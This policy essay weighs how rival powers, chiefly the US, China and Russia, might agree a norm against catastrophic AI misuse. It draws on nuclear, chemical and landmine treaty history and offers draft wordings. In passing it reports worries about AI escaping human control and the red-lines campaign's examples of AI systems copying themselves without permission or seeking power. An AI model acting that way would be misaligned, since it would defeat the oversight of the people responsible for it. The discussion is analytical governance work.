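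The chemical industry is mostly private as well, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass criminal laws and open factories to inspectors. Governments could take on similar duties for AI, so private ownership is not much of a barrier to a norm on use or a limit on development. But it does make it harder to tell whether a government is responsible for what a company does. The three US agencies alleged that Chinese companies had copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation, but none that direct companies to distil American models. If a company's model were later used in an attack, its government could plausibly deny any involvement.

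### An attack may not show who was behind it, or that AI was used

A laboratory can analyse a pathogen from an outbreak, but the pathogen contains no record of what its maker asked a chatbot. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have kept logs of the conversation, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the only log may be his own.

Even when AI was clearly involved in an incident, it may not be clear who directed it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to notify each other of AI threats, but Peter Richardson of the consultancy Counterpoint Research warned that it would be hard to define what should trigger a notification. He told AFP that it is often very difficult to tell quickly whether a state, a rogue actor or an accident caused an AI incident (Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*).

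Nuclear explosions are unmistakable, and the debris holds clues to where the material came from. Biological attacks are much harder to trace. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took until 2008 to name the man it held responsible, who had worked in a US Army laboratory. Cyberattacks are also hard to trace, and AI-assisted attacks will often be biological attacks or cyberattacks.

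A norm on AI use has a disadvantage compared with a limit on development, which inspectors could in principle check at a data centre before anyone was harmed. Other states can condemn a misuse only after it has happened, and only if they know who was responsible. If the norm prohibits mass killing itself and treats the role of AI as secondary, states would not have to prove that a model helped. They would still have to identify the culprit, which is a question of verification.

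### The technology outruns the texts

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after long negotiations, and entered into force in April 1997. An AI treaty with the same gap that entered into force in December 2026 would have opened for signature before ChatGPT was released.

Acting early is not a simple solution. Chesterman cites David Collingridge's dilemma: a new technology is easiest to regulate before anyone understands its risks, and by the time people do, changing course is hard. Even a single government can struggle to keep an AI policy in place. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme for controlling exports of AI chips, in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026. The change of president did more to undo the rule than any change in technology, but an international agreement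 would have to survive both kinds of change.

Nuclear weapons also developed quickly at first, from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb in about seven years. The underlying physics then stayed the same, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 still applies to the weapons that states have today. But limits on AI development usually refer to some measure of a model's size or ability, and these measures soon become outdated. Rules about use last longer. German chemists discovered nerve agents in the 1930s, after governments had signed the Geneva Protocol, but the protocol still covered them because it banned the use of "other gases" and all analogous materials.

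### Nobody agrees how large the danger is

Boulanin and colleagues drew on more than 200 experts and found that views diverge on how likely and how severe AI's risks are. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, thinks it increasingly plausible that machines could escape human control, while many others in AI think this implausible and a distraction from harms already under way.

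Governments have also wavered. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and several countries set up safety institutes. Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit was about "AI Action", which many attendees compared to a trade show. Chesterman saw signs in mid-2026 that concern about cybersecurity was changing attitudes again, after Anthropic released a model with unusual hacking ability.

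Nuclear and chemical diplomacy gained force once everyone could see the harm. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control before anyone had used the bomb, but governments drew up formal plans only after Hiroshima. Many governments had agreed in 1899 not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, yet Chesterman thinks the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the use of gas in the trenches of the First World War. He adds that consensus may not be enough, since scientists broadly agree about climate change but governments still find it hard to act.

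When governments disagree about how likely an attack is, they will find it harder to agree on expensive rules than on inexpensive ones. Suppose again that an attack would do 100 units of damage to a country and safeguards would cost 5. A government that expects the safeguards to cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 1% saves 9 units on average, so it will pay for them. A government that puts the chance at only 2% to begin with can save at most 2, so it won't. Both would still condemn the attack and could promise never to carry one out. Limits on development need far more agreement about the danger, because countries must give something up in advance, often a great deal.

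### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies could cause harm on a large scale, are dual-use and matter to rival powers. On this basis, writers on AI have borrowed useful ideas about deterrence and arms races. Most of them still reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a technology with uses throughout the economy rather than a weapon.

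The nuclear comparison is least useful as a model for institutions. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But according to most of the analyses in the review, software is harder to monitor than uranium, companies play a far larger part in AI, and AI moves faster than institutions respond. The comparison is more useful for controlling inputs. Advanced chips are physical objects with few suppliers, so governments might control them somewhat as they control uranium, though chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect.

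Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy remains valuable where the two cases differ, because there are lessons in failures too. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. According to the same account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else, and a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would look like.

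However, there was only one nuclear age, so nobody can test how a different plan would have turned out. Hatz also searched only for works in English, so her review is a poor guide to the lessons Chinese or Russian officials draw from the same history.

### Chips and copying

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the strictness of the controls has varied. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for certain chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). On 16 November the department tightened the controls again.

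Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips were renting them in foreign data centres, a gap in the old rules that the new one aims to close. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a think tank's estimate that this could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies based in China, or in other restricted countries such as Russia, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if a data centre later takes on such customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Officials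 will decide applications case by case rather than ban these exports outright (The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

The Commerce Department released the rule on the day Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), so Beijing may have read the rule partly as a bargaining move. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

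The dispute over copying grew during the same year. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, after similar complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers and called the copying the core of their strategy. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the charge was groundless and that Washington wanted a monopoly over computing power.

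Each side has a point. The Straits Times reported that Reuters had examined more than 300 Chinese documents and found widespread use of American models' output. But Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, which gives some support to the Chinese complaint of a double standard (Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The agencies' public account is also careless in places. Their list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied by mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September.

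The two sides also dispute how much the copying matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering and algorithms. Anyone who accepts the American view will expect China to lose ground if the copying stops, and will be reluctant to sign anything that gives China time to catch up by other means.

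### Why a safety proposal can look like a trap

If the United States proposed that all countries register large stocks of AI chips to make secret weapons projects harder, Chinese officials would see it asking where their chips are while trying to stop them from getting more. American officials have been frank about wanting to win. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, and his department helped write the November chip rule. He also announced the two countries' AI notification system that month.

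If Beijing proposed that both countries slow down until they understood the risks better, many in Washington would suspect that Chinese developers meant to use the pause to catch up, particularly if they kept distilling American models during it. Joint safety research would also raise suspicions on both sides. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing the more complex technologies required a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

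A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models might do more than any other single measure to keep those models from terrorists, but it would be especially awkward because the burden would fall largely on China. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. Singh reports that Chinese developers already fear American restrictions on their open-weight models.

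In each of these cases the suspicion may be correct even if the proposal is sincere, because the same measure can reduce a danger and hold a rival back. Assurances of good faith won't change that. A promise not to use AI for mass killing is easier to accept, since neither side would lose chips, customers or models.

### Features that make agreement easier

Some of AI's distinctive features help. The supply of advanced chips is concentrated, and several of the works Hatz reviewed argue that this lets governments control AI development in a way they can't through data or algorithms. The November rule partly illustrates this, since one government used its control over chips to set conditions for data centres worldwide. But that control belongs mainly to the United States, and Chinese officials are unlikely to see it as shared. It is also less effective against misuse than against development,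 because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

There are also few frontier developers. In their complaint about copying, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and the models of four American ones. The list is incomplete, omitting Meta, for instance, but it gives an idea of the numbers. Two governments have jurisdiction over all ten companies, whereas chemical weapons inspectors have to deal with thousands of factories. The small number of developers helps most with measures taken before a release, such as testing and guarding the weights, because after an open-weight release anyone with the right computers may be running the model.

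Washington and Beijing also have good reason to fear attackers who belong to neither side, but there is little public evidence that they fear such attacks enough to make sacrifices for protection. The best evidence is probably their agreement to warn each other of AI threats, which Richardson called a first practical guardrail, though he didn't expect it to lead to a comprehensive framework. But sending a warning requires little sacrifice, and neither government has yet given up a profitable model, or the right to publish one, to keep it from terrorists.

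## Deciding what the norm forbids

A rule that only asked governments to keep AI-designed pathogens from terrorists would cost them little. A rule that stopped companies from training more powerful models would cost the leading countries a technology on which they are staking their economies and armed forces. Proposals for a norm differ mainly in scope, that is, in which conduct, actors and systems they cover. From the narrowest to the widest, they would:

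- keep dangerous capabilities from non-state groups;
- bar states from particular uses of AI;
- require safeguards on every frontier model;
- halt the development of superintelligence.

A wider rule doesn't always include the narrower ones. A government that stopped training frontier models could still use its existing ones to black out a rival's cities.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups

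The narrowest rule would require each government to make it a crime to use AI in making weapons of mass destruction, and to oblige AI companies to guard against it. Most of the burden would fall on the companies, which would have to screen customers and perhaps withhold some models. Developers that publish their models' weights would lose most, since they can't screen users. The rule would protect every country from terrorists, but not from other countries' armies.

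Few governments would openly refuse a norm against catastrophic AI misuse. In May 2026, Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. But China would probably object if the details ruled out open-weight releases, and developing countries would probably object if the details kept useful models from them.

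Rival powers have agreed a similar rule before. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires all states to refuse support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against such efforts, and to control related materials. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties bind even countries that never joined the treaties on these weapons.

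*Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the Council's five permanent members agreed on the resolution after exchanging drafts from October 2003, at times every three or four days. Early drafts called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments if necessary, and China, the last of the five to agree, did so only after the others had dropped that word. The drafters also removed the phrase "illicit acquisition", which implied that some states could lawfully acquire weapons of mass destruction. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that the resolution would legitimise the arsenals of those that had them. The drafters added two references to disarmament to the preamble, but Brazil still complained that the balance was wrong.

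Leaving out states' own weapons made agreement easier but created a gap. The resolution defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Datan finds it unclear whether this definition would have covered the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, because people had deliberately blurred its links with the Pakistani state. An AI company with close ties to its government would raise the same doubt.

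UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already applies to some misuse of AI. Someone who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help breaks the laws that the resolution requires states to pass. But its controls on "related materials" extend to a technology only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government could add a dangerous model's weights to its list, but until the weights are covered in one of these ways, the resolution doesn't clearly oblige anyone to control them. It also doesn't cover cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals.

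By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report on what they had done to comply, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. But the committee that monitors the resolution told the United Nations that full implementation "remains a long-term task". The text took about six months to negotiate, and states are still carrying it out more than two decades later.

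### Barring particular uses by states

States could also promise not to use AI for certain purposes themselves, such as designing a biological weapon or shutting down a city's water supply. Their armed forces and intelligence services would lose options, and the most capable would lose the most. The rule would mainly protect civilians in rival countries.

The United States, China and Russia all have reason to resist. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had entered US energy and water networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid, and American prosecutors have charged Russian officers over blackouts in Ukraine. A government that values this kind of access will hesitate to give up the best tools for using it. Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring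 om militær kunstig intelligens* reported that the United States and China declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI in February 2026. Only 35 of the more than 80 countries at the meeting endorsed it. Officials described a fear of falling behind less restrained rivals.

However, governments have sometimes banned a weapon before their armies came to rely on it. In 1995 they agreed a protocol against blinding lasers, under the same UN weapons convention as the stalled talks on autonomous weapons. The United States was developing such lasers, and a Chinese state company was advertising one for export, but hardly any army had them in service.

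The drafters also kept the laser ban narrow. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and it prohibits selling or giving them to anyone. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol doesn't apply if one of these incidentally blinds someone during legitimate use. A similar promise on AI would be easiest for capabilities that no army yet depends on. Judging from public evidence, AI-designed pathogens are probably still in that category. AI-assisted hacking no longer is, since governments have documented hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks, according to GCSP.

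Great powers that want a ban but don't trust one another to keep it may attach conditions, called reservations, when they join, as many states did with the Geneva Protocol of 1925. France, Britain and the Soviet Union, for example, declared that the protocol would not bind them against a country that had not joined or that used gas first. In effect, they turned a ban on gas into a promise not to use it first. The reservations made wary governments willing to join, but also gave them a reason to keep stockpiles. The United States didn't ratify the protocol until 1975, and even then it reserved the right to retaliate with gas, though not with germs.

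A government might attach a similar reservation to an AI norm, promising not to use AI against a rival's power grid unless the rival did so first. It would then keep its tools ready, and after a blackout it would have to decide who had struck first. That is often unclear after a cyberattack, though it seldom was after a gas attack on a battlefield.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it has lasted well. The convention prohibited the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, even though its lists of chemicals did not include that family of poisons. Its members updated the lists the following year.

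A purpose rule would suit AI too, but it would be harder to apply. An inspector who finds tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient at a site with no factory that needs it can infer its purpose. Investigators could not infer intent from model weights in this way, so they would have to look at other evidence, such as a user's conversations with the model, the data used to retrain it or orders from laboratory suppliers.

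### Requiring safeguards on every frontier model

A rule on safeguards would apply before anyone misused a model, and could also prevent some accidents and losses of control. The main recent proposal is *The Essential Convergence*, which Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It calls for a global compact on four extreme risks: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control.

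The compact would apply extra safeguards to models trained with at least about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. Developers would test these models before release and report serious incidents, such as stolen model weights or a failed biological safeguard, within about 72 hours. National governments would keep their own laws, and there would be no world regulator. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, called the compact "a rather light form of regulation", according to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch.

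Its supporters argue that governments are already moving this way. South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point for its most closely regulated systems, and a Chinese standards body has a special tier near the same level. A draft bill in the US Congress would use a similar threshold. New York's law on frontier models sets a reporting window of about 72 hours. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to design a scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release.

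These measures are similar, but each government adopted or proposed its own for domestic reasons, and none of the measures includes a commitment to another country. The American scheme is also voluntary, and Trump's order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. The ICT4Peace Foundation's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* does not list Russia among the powers whose policies are converging.

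It is also uncertain whether all four risks belong in the text. The same press note describes the compact's minimum safeguards as a way to prevent two "ultimate dangers": irreversible loss of control and AI that enables weapons of mass destruction. Manipulation is not on that list, and negotiators might do well to leave it out too. Governments often describe their opponents' speech as manipulation, so a clause on it could take years to negotiate.

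Developers would give up time and some secrecy, and might have to withhold a model that failed its tests. That risk would be greatest for companies that publish weights, because users can remove whatever safeguards the tests relied on. The US government would resist anything compulsory. Countries that build no frontier models would give up little. The Strategic Foresight Group argues that these countries could also enforce safeguards by refusing to buy models that lack them.

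### What a computing threshold measures

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications that the chips perform. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to perform 10²⁶. Regulators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because few companies can afford runs of that size.

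However, a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated as a measure of danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. The threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

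A compute threshold can also miss some models from the start. DeepSeek trained R1, its near-equal to OpenAI's o1, with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of the lower end of the compact's threshold range. Distillation makes it even easier for developers to stay below the threshold.

The GCSP commentary suggests reviewing the threshold as algorithms improve and also considering what a model can do. That would make the rule more accurate but more complicated. Negotiators would need tests that both American and Chinese laboratories trusted, and each time they revised the threshold they would have to argue again about whose companies it burdened.

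### The call for red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree "clear and verifiable" prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 people and more than 90 organisations have now signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed at the launch, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

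The call does not endorse a particular red line, but its organisers give examples of two kinds. Some would restrict what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons. Others would restrict what AI systems do, such as copying themselves without permission. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains that a ban on using AI to make a biological weapon binds the user, while a ban on AI systems that help to make one binds the developer, who would have to show in advance that the system will refuse such requests, including from people trying to trick it.

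Some of these behaviours are much easier to define than others. A system's copying of itself is visible, but "power-seeking" could describe a system that requests more computing time to finish a harmless job. The article recommends describing clear cases on both sides of a line and narrowing the grey area between them. It concludes that even with a perfect definition, developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will not cross the line. Governments that took such a rule literally would therefore have to keep most current models off the market.

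The organisers hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and discuss them at a UN meeting in July. They hoped that by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of ministers would start them. So far they have reported six workshops in five countries, contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries, and agreement among participants on six areas of concern, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They do not name the United States, China or Russia among the governments that took part in the workshops.

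By December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement demanded in the call. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The campaign has probably helped spread the idea of red lines, but little has been done to define one that a great power would accept.

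### Halting the development of superintelligence

The broadest norm would forbid anyone to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a complete treaty to do this. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the lower end of the Strategic Foresight Group's band, and require approval and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

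Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Better algorithms would steadily make these limits less effective, so the treaty would also restrict research into such algorithms. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

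The treaty proposal acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some useful AI, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments might also abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. In return, the treaty would protect everyone from losing control of superintelligence and from attackers using more capable models. It would deliberately leave existing models in use, though, so it would do little about the misuse they already allow.

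Scher and colleagues accept that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree, but argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable in any other field. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to surpass people at every task. That is a remarkable number of worried experts, but a sceptical president can point out that most respondents gave a lower figure. The treaty would also need almost universal support. By the same estimates, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

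### Narrow or wide

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) offers a simple model that helps explain why narrow rules are easier to agree. Members of a group decide whether to follow a norm, and each one who follows it gives up a fraction *c* of what they have. If too few follow it, a disaster happens with probability *r* and everyone loses a fraction *m*. A member whose decision settles the outcome therefore gains by following the norm only if *r* × *m* is greater than *c*.

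Suppose a disaster would take half of what a country has. If following a rule meant giving up 2% of what it has, the country should accept the rule if it thinks the chance of disaster without the rule is above 4%. If the rule meant giving up 20%, the chance would have to be above 40%. In their simulations, LaCroix and Mohseni found that cooperation did best when groups were small, cooperating meant giving up little, and people thought the risk was high. Their model describes AI researchers who copy whichever strategy does better, so its numbers can't be used to predict what governments will do.

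However, a rule that covers only terrorists may miss the main danger, because states may be more likely to have the skill for a catastrophic attack. States might even take the rule as approval of anything it doesn't mention, as countries feared when they negotiated Resolution 1540. The Security Council dealt with part of that problem by stating that the resolution did not alter anyone's obligations under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Negotiators could copy that clause for AI-designed pathogens, which the Biological Weapons Convention already covers, but they would have no comparable treaty to cite for cyberattacks.

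A wide text can also fail by attracting support only because it avoids the hardest questions. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The resolution's 13 points cover issues including human rights, access for developing countries and the dangers of monopoly, but it explicitly excludes military uses. Western governments objected most strongly to its provisions on sharing technology. A text on misuse that also covered such issues would face the same disputes.

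Some proposals would set stricter rules for more dangerous AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a protocol that would prohibit developing AI that poses an extreme risk until sufficient safety measures exist, and would treat less dangerous systems more lightly. A core group could adopt it before everyone else joined. Governments could also begin with a narrow rule and widen it later, as they did after the Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological and chemical weapons. But they did not ban possession of biological weapons until 1972 or of chemical weapons until 1993, and they may not have that long with AI.

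The most promising rule for rival powers is probably one that bans very few acts but applies to everyone, including states. A short list of banned acts limits what each power has to give up, and including states answers the charge that the great powers are only restraining others.

### Three possible wordings

The differences are easier to see in actual sentences. These three are illustrative drafts.

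- Terrorism draft: "Every state shall take effective measures to stop people and groups outside its authority from using AI to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons."
- Purpose draft: "No state shall use AI, or help anyone else to use it, for the purpose of causing mass death or the collapse of systems on which civilian life depends."
- Testing draft: "No state shall let anyone release an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until independent tests have shown that it would not help users to cause mass death."

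| | Terrorism draft | Purpose draft | Testing draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarity** | Each state judges whether its own measures are "effective" | Purpose is hard to prove, and "collapse" has no agreed meaning | The number is exact, but "independent" and "help" are not |
| **Cost to the United States** | Low: more duties for its companies | High: lost military options | High: compulsory tests, which it now rejects |
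| **Cost to China** | Moderate: pressure on open-weight developers | High: lost military options | High: some open-weight releases might fail |
| **Cost to Russia** | Low | High: lost military options | Low: no publicly known models of this size |
| **Can others see a breach?** | Weak laws, yes; weak enforcement, perhaps only after an attack | The damage, yes; the culprit and the role of AI, often not | A public release, yes; secret government use, no |
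| **Durability** | Good | Good | Poor unless the parties keep revising the number |

Read literally, the purpose draft would forbid nuclear retaliation that AI had helped to plan. All three powers keep nuclear weapons that could kill millions, and all three may use AI to analyse warnings or plan strikes. A nuclear power would either refuse to sign the draft or sign with a reservation so broad that little of the rule remained.

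Negotiators could solve this by naming the forbidden acts: "No state shall use AI, or help anyone else to use it, to make biological or chemical weapons or to disable systems on which civilians depend for survival." Law-abiding states would give up almost nothing by accepting the part about weapons, because existing treaties already prohibit them from making such weapons. Sceptics could fairly say that this part therefore adds little. Combined with the terrorism draft, though, it would add a duty to police AI companies, which those treaties do not spell out.

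The part about civilian systems would be new and much harder for governments to accept. The laws of war sometimes allow an army to attack a power station that supplies enemy forces, and governments would want to keep that right, as well as the right to retaliate. Drafters would be wise to put the two parts in separate sentences, so that a state could attach a reservation to the rule on power and water without weakening the rule on pathogens. The United States made a similar distinction in 1975, when it kept the right to answer a chemical attack in kind but not a biological one.

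## Choosing the coalition and the forum

A government with a draft rule against AI-made pathogens could negotiate it with its main rival, with a group of sympathetic countries or at the United Nations. These forums differ in their members and in how they reach decisions, so the choice of forum affects who can block the rule.

### Who can block an agreement

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If each party were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that all 128 accepted would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real governments follow their allies, and small countries seldom block a text alone, so the outcome depends mostly on a few states with strong reasons to object, which tend to be the critical states.

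No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons and security are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. Governments can also call their own conference, invite whom they like and adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, though the treaty will bind only the states that join it.

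None of these procedures lets a majority impose a restraint on the United States, China or Russia, but the choice of forum determines when other states need the great powers' consent. If the great powers draft the text, they have agreed to it before anyone else sees it. They can't weaken a text that other states draft without them, but they may never join it.

### Great powers first: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

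In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Every country could vote for it because it settled very little. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union, did the detailed work. Each alliance had five seats, and the other eight went to countries outside the alliances, including India, Mexico and Sweden. France refused to take its seat, and communist China was not a member.

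The United States presented a draft treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented a rival draft the following month. Both would have barred new countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they differed over West Germany. Washington was considering a NATO fleet, the Multilateral Force, in which sailors from several countries would operate ships carrying nuclear missiles. The American draft left room for this fleet and the Soviet draft prohibited it, because Moscow did not want West German officers to have any role in controlling nuclear weapons.

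For about a year neither side changed its position. In the autumn of 1966, American and Soviet officials met privately and agreed on wording that barred nuclear powers from transferring the weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". That ruled out the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, but the Johnson administration and most of the allies had already lost interest in it. The text did not mention the American bombs stored under American guard in West Germany and other NATO countries, and Moscow did not press the issue.

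The American and Soviet governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967 that left the article on inspections blank. Western European countries wanted their own nuclear agency, Euratom, to do the inspecting, which Soviet officials dismissed as self-inspection. The compromise let countries negotiate as a group with the International Atomic Energy Agency. By March 1968 the two governments had a joint text, two years and seven months after the first American draft.

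The other members of the committee had little say over the central prohibition, but they could refuse to join, and they used this to win concessions. The superpowers' draft of 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico and others pressed for duties in the body of the treaty, and the final text commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It also protects the right to civilian nuclear energy. The treaty was to run for 25 years, rather than indefinitely as the superpowers had proposed, and its members would then decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

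The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it came into force in 1970. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty is not the only reason, since some countries decided they could rely on an ally's weapons or could not afford their own.

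The treaty's weakness is resentment among states without nuclear weapons, which complain that they kept their half of the bargain while the nuclear powers did not. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the latest conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reported. It was the third failure in a row. None of these failures has led to mass withdrawals, which suggests that most members still think the treaty serves them.

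If the United States and China followed this example, they would draft a short rule on AI-made weapons in private and then offer it to everyone else. They would probably have to offer something in return for support, perhaps access to defensive tools or to the models themselves. The method depends on the two powers wanting to keep a weapon from others more than they want to use it against each other. That condition held for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. It probably holds now for pathogens in the hands of terrorists, but hardly for cyberattacks by states. Russia might then be in the position France was in in 1968, as a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the Security Council that had no part in writing the rule.

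### Willing states first: the landmine ban

The landmine ban began with a failure in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now deals with autonomous weapons. In May 1996 its parties tightened their rules on mines, requiring that anti-personnel mines be detectable and that those laid outside marked and guarded areas destroy themselves after a time. Governments could put off some of these requirements for nine years. Several dozen countries already wanted a complete ban, but the consensus rule limited them to what the most reluctant government would accept.

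Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria supplied a draft. The United States wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva, because Russia and China were members, but negotiations there never started.

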